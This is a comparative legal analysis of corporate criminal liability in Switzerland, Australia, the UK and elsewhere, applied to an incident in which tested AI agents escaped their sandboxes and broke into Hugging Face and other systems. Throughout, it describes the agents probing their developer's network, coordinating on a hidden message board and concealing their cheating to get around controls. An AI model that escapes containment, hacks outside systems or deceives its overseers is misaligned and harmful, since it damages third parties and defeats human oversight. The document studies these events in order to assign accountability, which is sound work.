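Lenz & Staehelin's *Leading case on the criminal liability of corporations for money laundering* (2016) explains the difference. Under paragraph 1, the company is at fault because its poor organisation hides the offender, and under paragraph 2 because its poor organisation let the offence happen. Suppose someone at a chemical plant orders workers to dump waste in a river. Pollution is not on paragraph 2's list of offences, so only paragraph 1 can apply. If the plant's records are too disordered for investigators to work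 out who gave the order, a court can convict the company. If the records point to a particular manager, that manager faces trial and the company does not, however poor its environmental controls were.

The maximum fine under either paragraph is CHF 5 million, roughly US$6 million. The court sets the fine according to the seriousness of the offence and of the organisational failings, the damage, and what the company can afford. The state can also recover the profits of the crime, with no cap on the amount.

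### Somebody must still have committed a crime

In February 2005 a company received about €5 million from a fraud in an account at PostFinance, the banking arm of Swiss Post. The company's director soon asked for CHF 4.6 million in cash, supposedly to buy a gemstone. The chief cashier checked with a compliance officer, who approved the payment. According to Bär & Karrer's *Criminal Liability of Corporations Requires Actual Proof of an Underlying Offence* (2016), a briefing by another Swiss law firm, prosecutors dropped the case against the cashier for lack of intent and never investigated the compliance officer. They charged Swiss Post under paragraph 2 instead. A court in Solothurn convicted it in 2011 and fined it CHF 250,000, but the cantonal appeal court acquitted it in 2015.

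The prosecutor took the case to the Federal Supreme Court, arguing that the company as a whole could meet the definition of money laundering even if no single employee did. The court rejected this in October 2016 (BGE 142 IV 333). Under both paragraphs, prosecutors must first prove a predicate offence, which means that at least one person committed a complete crime, including the required state of mind. They need not convict or even identify that person, but it is not enough to show that information exposing the fraud was available somewhere in the company. According to Lenz & Staehelin, the court thought that requiring less than a proven offence would amount to strict liability, which the legislature had expressly wanted to avoid. The prosecutor must also identify specific measures that were necessary and missing, since the crime alone does not prove bad organisation.

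The Swiss court therefore rejected the approach that the American appeals court allowed in the Bank of New England case, where jurors could add up what different employees knew. Macaluso and Garbarski (2017) welcomed the clarification in *La responsabilité pénale de l'entreprise après l'arrêt « La Poste Suisse »*. Garbarski also wrote the briefing for Bär & Karrer, a firm that advises companies and so has reason to like the result. Other scholars had argued for the prosecutor's view, which has merit. Paragraph 2 is meant to make companies prevent crime, but under this ruling a bank is safer from conviction if the relevant knowledge is spread among many employees than if one of them has all of it.

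Proving even one person's state of mind can be difficult. In September 2025 the Supreme Court ruled in the case of a bank employee accused of opening accounts with false customer data and knowingly handling criminal money. It held that even a serious breach of anti-laundering rules does not by itself show intent (Villard 2025, *Teilfreispruch wegen fehlenden subjektiven Tatbestands*).

### The cases so far

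Weber and Baumgartner (2023), in *Zur Schutznormqualität von Art. 102 Abs. 2 StGB*, cite a complaint by the anti-corruption group Transparency Switzerland that companies rarely face prosecution. The best-known recent cases involve commodity traders and one bank, and all fall under paragraph 2 of Article 102.

| Company and first decision | Predicate offence | Fine | Recovery of profits or benefits | Outcome |
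|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Suisse, 2022 | Laundering money for Bulgarian drug traffickers | CHF 2 million | CHF 19 million | Acquitted on appeal in 2024 and again in 2026 |
| Gunvor, 2019 | Bribery in the Republic of Congo and Ivory Coast | CHF 4 million | Almost CHF 90 million | Final |
| Gunvor, 2024 | Bribery in Ecuador | CHF 4.3 million | Nearly CHF 82.3 million | Final |
| Glencore, 2024 | Bribery by a business partner in the Democratic Republic of Congo | CHF 2 million | US$150 million | Final |
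| Trafigura, 2025 | Bribery in Angola | CHF 3 million | US$145.6 million | Under appeal |

The first Gunvor case is a very clear example of organisational fault. According to the Office of the Attorney General of Switzerland's *Commodities trader Gunvor held criminally liable for acts of corruption* (2019), the company had no code of conduct, compliance programme, internal audits or anti-corruption training. Gunvor paid agents tens of millions of dollars in commissions without checking what they did. By the time of the Ecuadorian bribes, it had anti-corruption measures, but the Office's *GUNVOR SA held criminally liable for acts of corruption in Ecuador* (2024) calls them "manifestly insufficient".

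When the prosecutors set Gunvor's fine in 2019, they took account of its efforts since 2012 to improve its organisation. In a second case, they later established that the bribery in Ecuador had run from at least February 2013 to February 2017, so the period of reform they had credited overlapped with four years of bribery. The improvements may have been genuine but too slow.

The predicate offence was easy to establish in both Gunvor cases, because a court had already convicted an individual over the African bribes and three people had pleaded guilty in the United States over the Ecuadorian ones. Pycraft (2026) notes that another former employee is appealing against a conviction, but both orders against the company are final.

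Prosecutors applied the rule more broadly in Glencore's case. The mining group had failed to manage the risk that its business partner would bribe a Congolese official, according to the Office of the Attorney General of Switzerland's *Office of the Attorney General closes its criminal investigation against Glencore International* (2024). Yet prosecutors did not find that any Glencore employee had known about the bribery, as the company points out in *Swiss and Dutch investigations resolved*. Bär & Karrer had understood the PostFinance ruling to require an offender inside the company, and the only offender here was outside it, so Glencore might have had a defence. But it accepted the prosecutors' order, and no court ruled on the question.

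Trafigura went to trial in the Swiss Federal Criminal Court's first case against a company for bribing foreign officials. The court found that an Angolan official had received more than €4 million in transfers and about US$600,000 in cash while favouring the group in nine shipping and fuel contracts. *Trafigura* (Pycraft, 2026) reports that the court faulted the company for lacking adequate rules on supervising intermediaries and the money they received. The appeal judges confirmed in *Décision du 16 mars 2026* (Swiss Federal Criminal Court, 2026) that the verdict against the company is not yet in force. Only one of the three individual convictions is final.

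The Credit Suisse case depended on a single employee. In June 2022 the court found her guilty of money laundering and the bank guilty of failing to prevent it. Bluewin's *Federal Criminal Court acquits UBS in Bulgaria case* (2024) lists the sums the bank had to pay. The employee died in April 2023. In November 2024 the appeal judges acquitted the bank because her death made it impossible to examine whether she had broken the law (The Edge Malaysia). The case came back to them, and they cleared the bank again (SWI swissinfo.ch, *Swiss court clears UBS in Bulgaria case*) on March 4, 2026 (Coyle, 2026, *UBS cleared by Swiss appeal judges over Bulgarian drug money case*).

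By then the defendant was UBS, which had absorbed Credit Suisse. In April 2026 a judge dropped a separate case against UBS over Credit Suisse's loans to state companies in Mozambique. *Too big to jail*, a commentary on the order published by cdbf.ch, explains that Credit Suisse no longer existed and UBS had no influence over how it was organised at the time. This makes sense if guilt lies in the organisation, but it might let a company escape prosecution by merging. The appeal judges had taken the opposite view in 2024. Pycraft (2026), in *Mozambique in Bellinzona*, could not establish by late November whether the April order was final.

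### The Hugging Face break-in under Article 102

Switzerland has no obvious jurisdiction over the break-in at Hugging Face, but the case is a good test of its rule. Hacking is not on the list of offences in paragraph 2, which would otherwise be the natural choice because the main complaint against OpenAI is that it did not take reasonable precautions. Courts cannot add hacking by analogy, since the Swiss Confederation's *Swiss Criminal Code* (1937) opens with the rule that they may punish only what the law expressly makes an offence.

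That leaves paragraph 1, which could apply in principle because breaking into a secured computer system carries up to three years in prison and is therefore a misdemeanour. But under the PostFinance ruling, a human must have committed the offence, and paragraph 1 covers cases where that person cannot be identified. At OpenAI, probably no human committed the crime. In that case, better record-keeping would not have identified an offender.

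Swiss law makes intent easier to prove than American law does. In Switzerland, people act intentionally if they consider a result possible and accept it, whereas awareness of a risk is not enough under the American hacking statute. The attorney Elimu Kajunju's argument that a developer's later incidents are at least "knowing" would therefore have a better chance there than in the United States. But someone who sees the risk and trusts that nothing will happen is only negligent under Swiss law. Before it resumed testing on July 7, OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about, which suggests that its staff trusted the repairs. The on-call staff who let a test continue in June had seen agents probing OpenAI's own network, and may not have considered the risk to outsiders.

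If investigators did find an employee who had foreseen a break-in and accepted it, they could charge that employee, and paragraph 1 would no longer apply to the company. OpenAI would be liable only if the evidence proved that someone had the necessary intent, but the company's disorganisation kept investigators from identifying that person. This seems unlikely at a company that stores its staff's messages and test logs on its own servers.

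Swiss prosecutors can pursue this hacking offence only if the victim files a complaint, and Hugging Face chose to work with OpenAI instead. Recovering profits would also achieve little. Gunvor had to give up about twenty times as much in profits as it paid in fines, but OpenAI earned nothing from what its agents did at Hugging Face, which could not even have improved the agents' test scores. OpenAI could expect to lose at most the CHF 5 million fine, and it is doubtful that a fine of that size would deter a frontier AI developer.

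### Does paragraph 1 reward a company for naming a culprit?

Even when a human is guilty, paragraph 1 seems to reward a company for handing somebody over, because the company escapes liability once investigators can identify the offender. An AI developer might appoint a "responsible engineer" for every dangerous test, hoping that this person would take the blame. Bär & Karrer expected the PostFinance ruling to add to the pressure on individuals, because prosecutors would have to investigate them more thoroughly to prove the predicate offence.

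A defender of the rule could reply that a company can identify an offender only if it knows who decided what, and that knowing this is good for safety. If OpenAI had made one person responsible for acting on every sign that agents were escaping, that person might have seen the warnings from both May and June. Someone who held that job and could be prosecuted personally would also have a reason to stop a test.

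The reply is partly right. Naming someone as responsible does not make that person guilty, because they must have committed the crime. A company therefore gains nothing by appointing a scapegoat who acted in good faith. But the executives who design the organisation have different interests from the company. An executive who expected trouble might well prefer vague records, because clear ones may lead investigators to a senior manager, who could go to prison, whereas vague ones lead to a fine of at most CHF 5 million, which the shareholders pay.

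Paragraph 1 would matter more if somebody died, because Swiss law punishes negligent homicide, which requires no intent. If an escaped agent shut down a hospital's equipment and a patient died, the prosecutor would need to show only that someone's carelessness caused the death, and could prosecute the company if its poor organisation made that person impossible to identify. But a developer that recorded who ran an unsafe test would escape conviction, while one that took more precautions but kept worse records might not. A legislator who wanted safer tests would do better to extend the list of offences in paragraph 2.

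An extended list would still not solve the problem of the missing human. In *Forms of Robot Liability*, the German criminal law scholar Weigend looks for a version of organisational fault that would. He argues that rules transferring an employee's guilt to the company do not suit AI, because a machine's actions lack the blameworthiness of a human decision. He considers defective organisation a better basis for liability and cites Article 102(2) as a similar concept. In his model, the AI's harmful act takes the place of the human crime. To be liable, the company must control the AI, benefit from its work and have been at least negligent, for example by leaving it without proper oversight. He compares this to a dog owner's liability, which is easiest to justify when the dog is known to be dangerous.

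OpenAI would find it much harder to defend itself under this model. It controlled the agents, ran them for its own purposes, and had seen them break out before. It could still argue that it had fixed the known flaws and that its remaining precautions were reasonable. Weigend opposes strict liability because it might discourage useful AI, and he thinks legislators would have to enact special rules. He also notes that companies could otherwise escape liability by replacing employees with machines. In the PostFinance case, for example, if an AI agent had approved the CHF 4.6 million withdrawal, prosecutors would have had no cashier or compliance officer to investigate.

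### Australia: guilt through corporate culture

Part 2.5 of Australia's federal Criminal Code, which has covered most federal offences since 2001, may already allow a company to be convicted even if no individual is guilty. An employee's act counts as the company's if it falls within their job. Where the offence requires intent, knowledge or recklessness, the prosecutor must show that the company "expressly, tacitly or impliedly" authorised or permitted the offence.

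The Code lists four ways of showing this. Two concern the board or a manager senior enough to represent the company's policy. The other two concern corporate culture, which the Code defines as "an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice" in the company or in the part of it where the offence took place. A prosecutor can prove that the culture encouraged, tolerated or led to the offence, or that the company failed to create and maintain a culture that required people to obey the relevant law. The prosecution's case is stronger if the employee had good reason to expect that a senior manager would have approved the offence. A written ban is therefore a weak defence if everyone knew that managers ignored it.

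The question matters in practice in Australia because OpenAI's models accessed the websites of four Australian public bodies without authorisation. Australian hacking law extends to conduct abroad that has results in Australia, and a person "causes" access by substantially contributing to it. OpenAI's staff arguably made such a contribution by starting the tests. But for the basic offence, which covers data behind some form of access control, the prosecutor must also prove an intention to cause the access and knowledge that it was unauthorised.

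It is unclear whether a company's culture can supply that missing state of mind. On one reading, a company can permit an offence only if some person committed it in full, in which case Australian prosecutors have the same problem as Swiss ones. The wording also allows a second reading, in which the employee commits the act and the company's culture provides the fault, but no court appears to have settled the point. Even a conviction would cost little, since the maximum fine for a company is about A$200,000 per offence.

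Part 2.5 has a separate provision for crimes of negligence, which closely fits what happened at OpenAI. Under it, a court can consider the conduct of many employees together, and can infer negligence from a company's failure to provide adequate systems for getting information to the right people. At OpenAI, the leaders in charge of detection and response did not know about the message board that an internal team had seen in May. However, the hacking offence requires more than negligence.

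The Australian Law Reform Commission's 2020 review of corporate crime found that courts had barely considered the culture provisions. One reason is that Parliament excluded from Part 2.5 much of company, financial services and competition law, where many cases against companies arise. A culture is also hard to prove beyond reasonable doubt, and prosecutors do not need to prove one if they can show that a senior manager was involved. Companies facing strong cases also tend to plead guilty, so judges have few chances to interpret the law.

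Regulators can also often seek a civil penalty, which is easier than a prosecution. Commonwealth Bank failed to report more than 53,000 large cash deposits on time, largely because of a software error in its deposit machines, and in 2018 it agreed to a civil penalty of A$700 million. An official inquiry that year described a complacent culture at the bank, so prosecutors might have had some of the evidence they needed for a criminal case. Parliament has since added a failure-to-prevent offence for foreign bribery, which does not require prosecutors to prove anything about a company's culture.

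A prosecutor using the culture provisions against an AI developer would compare its written policies with the behaviour it rewarded. If the company was under pressure to release a model, the prosecutor would ask whether managers had fixed the launch date before the safety tests were finished, who could stop a test, whether anyone ever had, and how the company treated staff who caused a delay. The prosecutor could rely on the evaluation team's habits alone, so a careful safety department elsewhere in the company might not help the defence.

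The prosecution could point to tests in OpenAI's record that went on after warnings and without the usual monitor. The defence could point to the repairs in July and argue that being in a hurry is not a crime. The prosecution would also have to prove that the company's culture led to breaches of the hacking law in particular. The most damaging evidence would be that an engineer had warned of another break-in and a manager had replied that the launch could not wait. But if that manager was senior enough, the prosecutor could base the case on the manager and would hardly need to prove a culture.

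## United Kingdom: senior managers and the failure to prevent crime

In the United Kingdom, one guilty senior manager is enough to convict a company, whatever its culture. Since June 2026 this has applied to every kind of crime. Under the previous rule, in effect only directors could make a company guilty of a crime that requires mens rea, and prosecutors rarely managed to convict large companies. Parliament has also made it an offence for companies to fail to prevent certain crimes, and in 2007 it created a separate offence of corporate manslaughter.

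### Why large companies escaped

Under the previous rule, the identification doctrine, a company commits a crime only if someone who counts as its "directing mind and will" commits it. The leading case is Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass, decided in 1971 by the House of Lords, then the highest British court. A Tesco shop had advertised washing powder at a reduced price. When the reduced packets ran out, an assistant filled the shelf with full-price ones, and the shop's manager did not notice. Consumer law gave Tesco a defence if it had taken proper care and "another person" was at fault. The judges accepted this defence because the manager ran one of several hundred shops and took his orders from above, so in law he was "another person" and not Tesco.

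In *Corporate criminal liability under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, the criminal law scholar Jeremy Horder (2025) traces the doctrine to a moral principle stated by one of the judges in the Tesco case, that criminal courts do not generally punish people for the misdeeds of others. A director's guilt can count as the company's because directors, unlike anyone below them, however senior, have no superior inside the company.

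This works well for a company with one director, who probably knows about everything that happens there. In a large company, directors rarely commit the crime themselves. Horder describes a 1972 case in which a managing director, a technical director and the manager of a housing division were all involved in corrupt contracts. The Court of Appeal still quashed the company's conviction, because being a manager or a "high executive" was not enough to make someone's acts the company's own.

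Even a chief executive might not be senior enough to count as a company's directing mind. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which prosecutes major fraud and bribery, charged Barclays over its emergency fundraising in 2008, in which executives had allegedly hidden extra fees paid to Qatari investors. A judge dismissed the charges, and in 2018 the High Court refused to revive them. The board had not handed over full authority for the deal, so the chief executive was not the bank's directing mind for that purpose. The executives were tried and acquitted.

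### The senior manager test

Parliament responded by lowering how senior a person must be for their crime to count as the company's. Section 196 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 made this change for economic crimes such as fraud and bribery from December 26, 2023. Section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* replaced it on June 29, 2026, and covers any offence. If a senior manager commits a crime while "acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority", the company commits it too. Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) notes that the section passed through Parliament unchanged and attracted few headlines, if any.

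The Act defines a senior manager as an individual who plays a significant role in deciding how the whole or a substantial part of the company's activities are run, or in actually running them. According to Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026), whether someone qualifies depends on their real influence over decisions, not their job title. Mondaq explains that the act need only be of a type that the manager had general authority to perform, or that someone in that position would ordinarily perform, even if the crime itself was not part of the job.

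For crimes by senior managers, the British test is stricter on companies than the American rule, because the prosecutor does not have to show that the manager meant to benefit the company. A company can therefore be guilty even if it was the victim of its manager's crime. As in the United States, a good compliance programme is no defence.

It is hard to say where senior management ends. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, proposed the senior management test as one of several options. It thought the manager of a single shop would not usually count, but the people running one of a media company's two newspapers would. Horder asks what would happen if the company owned a string of local newspapers, each with an editor doing the same job. He also doubts that it makes sense to treat a company's head of IT as the company itself, since that person mostly follows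 policies that others have set.

### When is approving an unsafe AI test a crime?

An AI agent cannot be a senior manager, because the Act covers only individuals, but a senior manager might approve a test from which an agent escapes. At a frontier AI developer, the heads of research and security would probably count as senior managers, and the leader of an evaluation team might, but the on-call staff who let OpenAI's test continue in June would not.

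However, section 250 only makes a company liable for a crime its manager committed, and British law has no general offence of running an unsafe AI test. The prosecutor must therefore identify a crime that the manager committed by approving the test. Slaughter and May's *Global Investigations Bulletin* (2026) lists computer misuse, data protection, and health and safety among the areas the new rule could cover.

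The basic hacking offence in Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has the same gap as the American one. It would not cover a manager who expected the agents to stay in their sandbox, though it might cover one who knew they had broken into another company's network and let the test continue.

Data protection law may be a better fit, because it is a crime to obtain personal data "knowingly or recklessly" without the consent of the organisation that controls it. One of Anthropic's models got into a real company's database. If such a database contained personal details, and a senior manager had approved the test knowing that agents might take data from outsiders, a prosecutor could argue that the manager was reckless. The defence would reply that the manager never "obtained" anything, and it is unclear whether a person obtains data through an AI agent that picks its own targets. Clifford Chance's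 *Failure to prevent fraud* (2026) suggests that the new rule may enable specialist bodies, including the data protection regulator, to bring such cases.

According to TLT's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the rule applies to conduct from June 29 onwards. OpenAI's decision to resume testing on July 7 falls within that period, but its responses to the warnings of late May and June 27 came too early. The Act also exempts a company if all the conduct took place abroad and the company would not have been guilty had it done the same things itself. This would not necessarily protect an American developer whose agents broke into a British system, because the hacking offence covers attacks from abroad on computers in the UK. Google DeepMind would be even less able to rely on the exemption, because it is based in London.

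### Failing to prevent a crime

Parliament's other approach was to punish companies for failing to take precautions. Under a failure-to-prevent offence, the company is guilty of failing to stop the bribery or fraud rather than of committing it, whatever the rank of the person responsible. Parliament has created such offences for three groups of crimes, as Latham & Watkins' *Comparison of UK "Failure to Prevent" Offences* (2024) sets out.

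| | Bribery | Tax evasion | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Bribery Act 2010, section 7 | Criminal Finances Act 2017, sections 45 and 46 | Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, section 199 |
| Underlying crime | Bribing a person or a foreign official | Helping someone evade tax, in the UK or abroad | Fraud, false accounting and similar offences |
| Companies covered | All sizes | All sizes | Large ones only |
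| Must the offender intend to benefit the company? | Yes | No | Yes, or one of its clients |
| Company's defence | "Adequate" procedures | Reasonable procedures | Reasonable procedures |

The fraud offence, which has applied since September 1, 2025, is the newest and most detailed. Under the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, a prosecutor must first prove that a person associated with the company committed a fraud offence from a fixed list or helped someone else commit one. Associated persons are employees, agents, subsidiaries and their employees, and anyone else who performs services for the company or on its behalf. A contractor such as Irregular, which built test environments for Anthropic and Meta, could therefore be an associated person.

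The offender must also have intended to benefit the company, directly or indirectly, or a client to whom the offender was providing services on the company's behalf. The benefit does not have to materialise. In Horder's example, a bank's adviser tricks a customer into investing in a firm the adviser secretly owns. The bank may have to pay damages, but it has not committed the offence, because the adviser acted for private gain.

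Only large organisations can commit the offence, meaning those that met at least two of three conditions in the previous financial year: turnover above £36 million, assets above £18 million, and more than 250 employees. For a parent company, these conditions apply to the combined figures of the whole group. Frontier AI developers should easily exceed these thresholds.

Once the prosecutor has proved all this, the company must prove that it had reasonable procedures for preventing fraud or that it was reasonable to have none. If it cannot, the court can impose an unlimited fine. The government has published guidance on these procedures.

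Suppose an AI developer's sales representative wins a contract by lying to a customer about how the company tests its models. The representative has probably committed fraud, and the company is also guilty of an offence unless it can prove that it had reasonable safeguards. This rule is more lenient than the American one, but both punish lying about safety practices rather than the bad practices themselves.

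An AI agent does not fit the offence well. A prosecutor might argue that it "performs services" for the developer, but the Act refers to a person who does so, and in British statutes "person" covers people and organisations, not software. The associated person must also commit the fraud, which requires dishonesty. Hacking is not on the list of offences either. Ministers can add to the list without a new Act, but only crimes of dishonesty, money laundering, and offences similar to those already there. Covering hacking by AI agents would almost certainly require new legislation, and Parliament would have to decide what should take the place of the guilty human.

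### The record so far

Juries have hardly ever had to decide whether a company's precautions were good enough. The first to do so, in 2018, convicted Skansen Interiors, a refurbishment company with about 30 employees. Qureshi, Fernandez and Wilkinson recount in *The Jury is Out on Compliance in the First Test* that an employee had paid £10,000 and tried to pay another £29,000 to win two contracts. A new chief executive discovered the payments, stopped the last one, introduced an anti-bribery policy and reported the matter to the authorities.

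Skansen argued that a company of its size did not need elaborate controls. According to Simmons & Simmons' *First contested UK prosecution for failing to prevent bribery leads to conviction*, the prosecution replied that Skansen had trained nobody and had no policy that mentioned bribery by name. It also cited the blocked payment against the company, as a sign that earlier procedures had been inadequate. By then the company was dormant and had no assets, so the judge imposed no penalty. In *Killing a corpse and a shot in the foot* (2018), Barry and Richard doubted that other companies could learn much from the case. Ashurst points out that it also produced no judicial guidance on what "adequate" means, because juries do not give reasons.

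Large companies have mostly settled through deferred prosecution agreements (DPAs), in which prosecutors file charges and later drop them if the company pays and reforms as agreed. A judge must approve the deal as fair, reasonable, proportionate and in the interests of justice. In 2017 the engine maker Rolls-Royce agreed to pay £497 million, plus costs, over bribery in several countries dating back to 1989. The charges included conspiracy to corrupt, false accounting and failure to prevent bribery. The judge, Sir Brian Leveson, wrote that he had at first struggled to see when any company would be prosecuted if Rolls-Royce was not. He approved the deal mainly because of the company's extraordinary cooperation and its reforms. Two years later the Serious Fraud Office (SFO) closed its investigation of individuals without charging anyone.

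These two cases reflect badly on the system, because the small company that reported itself was convicted while the large one, whose staff had paid bribes for decades, was not. Prosecutors did not offer Skansen a DPA, according to the law firm survey *DPA tracker*, apparently because it could not pay a penalty, although its parent company was willing to pay.

Cases remain rare and slow. Ultra Electronics, a defence supplier, reported suspected corruption in 2018 but did not reach a DPA until May 1, 2026. It accepted that it had failed to prevent bribery, and the penalty was £10 million, plus £4.8 million in costs, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures £10m from British defence supplier*. The DPA was the agency's first in five years and its 13th overall, by Warlow's count in *SFO announces deferred prosecution agreement with Ultra Electronics*. The SFO has also charged an insurance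 broker over bribes in Ecuador, and Coyle reported in *United Insurance Brokers faces June 2027 trial over Ecuadorian bribery claims* (2025) that the trial would start in June 2027. If it goes ahead, a jury will hear one of the SFO's own failure-to-prevent cases for the first time. Crown prosecutors, not the SFO, brought the case against Skansen.

The tax offence has produced even less. By the end of 2025, more than eight years after the offence took effect, the tax authority had secured one decision to charge a company. It had 11 investigations open and had rejected 126 other possible cases, according to ICAEW's *Tax news in brief* (2026).

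Nobody had announced a prosecution for failing to prevent fraud when Clifford Chance reviewed the offence's first year in August 2026, and none appears to have followed by early December. The Serious Fraud Office (2026) refused to confirm or deny whether it had opened any investigations. The offence does not cover fraud from before September 2025, and complex investigations take years, so it is too early to judge how well it works. The bribery and tax offences have been in force much longer, so the small number of cases under them means either that companies have become very good at preventing these crimes or that prosecutors find few cases they can prove and afford to pursue. The number alone does not show which explanation is right, but an AI developer's lawyers could reasonably conclude from it that prosecution under a similar law is unlikely.

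### Corporate manslaughter

If somebody died in the UK because of an AI test, prosecutors could use an offence that does not require a guilty individual. Before that offence existed, a company could be convicted of manslaughter only if one of its directing minds was personally guilty. In 1987 a ferry, the Herald of Free Enterprise, left port with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The manslaughter case against its operator collapsed because the prosecution could not prove enough fault by any one senior person. Prosecutors won England's first manslaughter conviction of a company in 1994, against a small company that ran a canoe trip on which four teenagers drowned. Its managing director was closely involved in running the company's activity centre, and former instructors had warned him in writing about safety.

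The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 shifted the focus to the organisation. A company is guilty if the way it managed or organised its activities caused a death and was a gross breach of a duty of care it owed the victim. Senior management's way of running those activities must have been a substantial element of the breach. A breach is gross if the company's conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected. Jurors must consider whether the company broke health and safety law, and may also consider whether its attitudes or accepted practices encouraged the failure, much as in Australia's culture provisions. The fine has no upper limit, and the court can order the company to publicise its conviction.

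The Act has led to a few dozen convictions, nearly all of small and medium-sized companies. The first, in 2011, was of Cotswold Geotechnical Holdings, an eight-employee company fined £385,000 after a trial pit collapsed and killed a young geologist. The requirement about senior management probably explains much of this skew towards smaller companies. In a small company, senior managers decide how to dig a pit, whereas in a large one, someone several levels below them may decide. Prosecutors can also charge companies of any size with ordinary health and safety offences, which are easier to prove and can lead to similar fines.

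CAV Aerospace was one of the larger companies to be convicted of corporate manslaughter. In 2013 a stack of metal collapsed and killed a warehouse worker, after senior management had been warned repeatedly over several years about overstocking. A court fined the company £600,000 in 2015.

The case suggests how a prosecutor might argue if an escaped AI agent shut down a British hospital's systems and a patient died. The agent's legal status would not matter, just as that of the stack of metal did not. The prosecutor would point to the earlier escapes and the unused monitoring. Even if senior managers knew nothing of the escapes, the prosecutor could blame them for running an organisation in which warnings did not reach them. The developer could point to its repairs and deny that it owed a duty of care to the patients of a hospital it had never dealt with. The judge would have to decide whether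 it owed one.

This fits best of the three British routes, but it applies only after someone has died. None of the break-ins that the developers disclosed in 2026 is known to have killed anyone.

### Did Parliament choose the wrong repair?

Horder thinks the senior manager test was a mistake, and that Parliament should have made it an offence for companies of any size to fail to prevent serious crime. He imagines a board that sincerely forbids corruption and has just reminded all its managers of this. One of them pays a bribe anyway, and the company is guilty of bribery. "Failed to prevent bribery" would describe the company's part more accurately, and the company could answer that charge by proving it had taken good precautions. Horder warns that without such a defence, companies have a reason to cover up their senior managers' crimes while policing their junior staff.

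Horder notes that the Crown Prosecution Service and the Serious Fraud Office were among the many respondents who told the Law Commission they saw no merit in the Canadian and Australian versions of the test. The OECD has also criticised Canada's version as less effective than a failure-to-prevent offence.

The senior manager test has some advantages over failure-to-prevent offences. If a company's finance chief commits fraud, "failure to prevent" makes the company sound like a bystander to a crime by one of the people who run it. A defence based on procedures might also help a company whose executives approved excellent rules and then broke them. Clifford Chance expects convictions to be easier under the senior manager test, because prosecutors do not have to prove an intended benefit or choose from a short list of crimes. No failure-to-prevent offence covers hacking or misuse of personal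 data.

But the test could make AI developers less open about accidents. Deferred prosecution agreements are available only for a limited set of mostly economic crimes, so a developer that reported a senior manager's hacking offence could not negotiate one. Clifford Chance thinks companies may now find it harder to decide whether to report themselves.

A failure-to-prevent offence could also affect how warnings travel inside a company. Under the senior manager test, it helps OpenAI that its leaders did not know about the agents' message board, because a manager who does not know about a risk cannot be reckless about it. Under a failure-to-prevent offence, their ignorance would count against the company, because it would struggle to prove that it had reasonable procedures if warnings did not reach the people who could stop a test. Horder's preferred approach seems clearly better for safety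 on this point.

A failure-to-prevent offence would still require a human to have committed the underlying crime, but Horder describes another kind of offence that does not. Since 1974, British employers have had to protect the public from health and safety risks as far as is reasonably practicable, and they can be guilty of a breach even if nobody gets hurt. A similar duty for AI testing would let a prosecutor act on the warning signs of May or June without waiting for a break-in. Horder thinks such offences work best where an expert regulator inspects and advises companies before anything goes wrong, and Britain does not appear to have a regulator with those powers over frontier AI.

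## How courts and prosecutors judge a compliance programme

A good compliance programme can be a complete defence to certain charges in the United Kingdom, Italy and Spain. In the United States it is not a defence, but it can persuade prosecutors not to bring charges, and it can reduce the fine if the company is convicted. Who judges the programme, and who has to prove what, depends on the country and the stage of the case.

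| Effect of a good programme | Who judges it | Main evidence | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete defence in the UK, for failure-to-prevent offences | A jury | Witnesses and documents at a public trial | The company must prove that its procedures were reasonable, on the balance of probabilities |
| Complete defence in Italy | Judges | The written programme and how the company applied it before the crime | The company, if a senior person committed the crime; otherwise the prosecution |
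| Complete defence in Spain | Usually judges | Much the same as in Italy | Disputed |
| Lower fine in the US | The sentencing judge | A probation officer's report and submissions from both sides | The company must show that it qualifies, on the balance of probabilities |
| No charge in the US | Prosecutors | What the company shows them and what they find themselves | No formal burden, but the company has to persuade them |

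### A complete defence

The British government's guidance on preventing fraud sets out six principles. Senior managers should commit themselves to preventing fraud, and the company should assess its risks, adopt procedures in proportion to them, check the people who act on its behalf, train its staff, and keep monitoring and reviewing its procedures. The older guidance on bribery has essentially the same six. Neither binds a jury, so a company could still win if it did things differently, and following every principle might not protect it if its procedures were too weak for the risks it faced. But according to the fraud guidance, it will rarely be reasonable for a company not to have assessed its risks at all.

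Italy's Legislative Decree 231 of 2001 is more prescriptive. It covers a list of offences, which has included breaking into computer systems since 2008. If a senior person commits one of them in the company's interest, the company escapes liability only by proving that it had adopted and effectively applied a suitable programme before the crime, that it had appointed an independent body to supervise the programme, that this body did its job properly, and that the offender used fraud to get around the programme. If a more junior person commits the crime, the prosecution has to show that poor supervision made it possible.

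The supervisory body must be able to start inquiries on its own initiative, so it must be independent of the managers it supervises. At an AI developer, such a body could demand the logs of a hacking test without the head of research's permission.

Courts can take years to settle these questions, as they did in the case of the construction company Impregilo. Its chairman and chief executive had misled investors by changing draft press releases about the group's finances. A judge acquitted the company in 2009. Italy's highest court overturned the acquittal a few years later, but a different panel of the same court cleared Impregilo in 2021. That panel held that a crime does not in itself prove that a compliance programme was inadequate, and that judges should assess the programme as it looked before the crime.

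Spain copied much of the Italian model into Article 31 bis of its Criminal Code in 2015, including the supervisory body and the requirement of fraud. Spanish judges disagree about who bears the burden of proof. In 2016 a narrow majority of the Supreme Court's criminal chamber treated the lack of a culture of compliance as part of the offence, which would mean the prosecution has to prove it. Seven of the 15 judges thought the company should have to prove its defence, and Spain's public prosecutors agree.

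These defences matter only after a person has committed a crime, so OpenAI would probably not need them for the Hugging Face break-in. If legislators let an AI agent's act take the place of the human crime, OpenAI could argue that its agents had evaded its controls fraudulently, as the Italian defence requires, because they hid their cheating and used unknown flaws to get out. That should not be enough, because developers now know that agents may deceive them, and a control that works only on honest agents is not suitable for containing agents trained to hack.

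### A lighter sentence

American judges consult the federal Sentencing Guidelines, which have been advisory since 2005. The chapter on organisations dates from 1991. The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2022), which writes the Guidelines, describes its approach as "carrot and stick", with lower fines for companies that police themselves and higher fines for those that tolerate crime.

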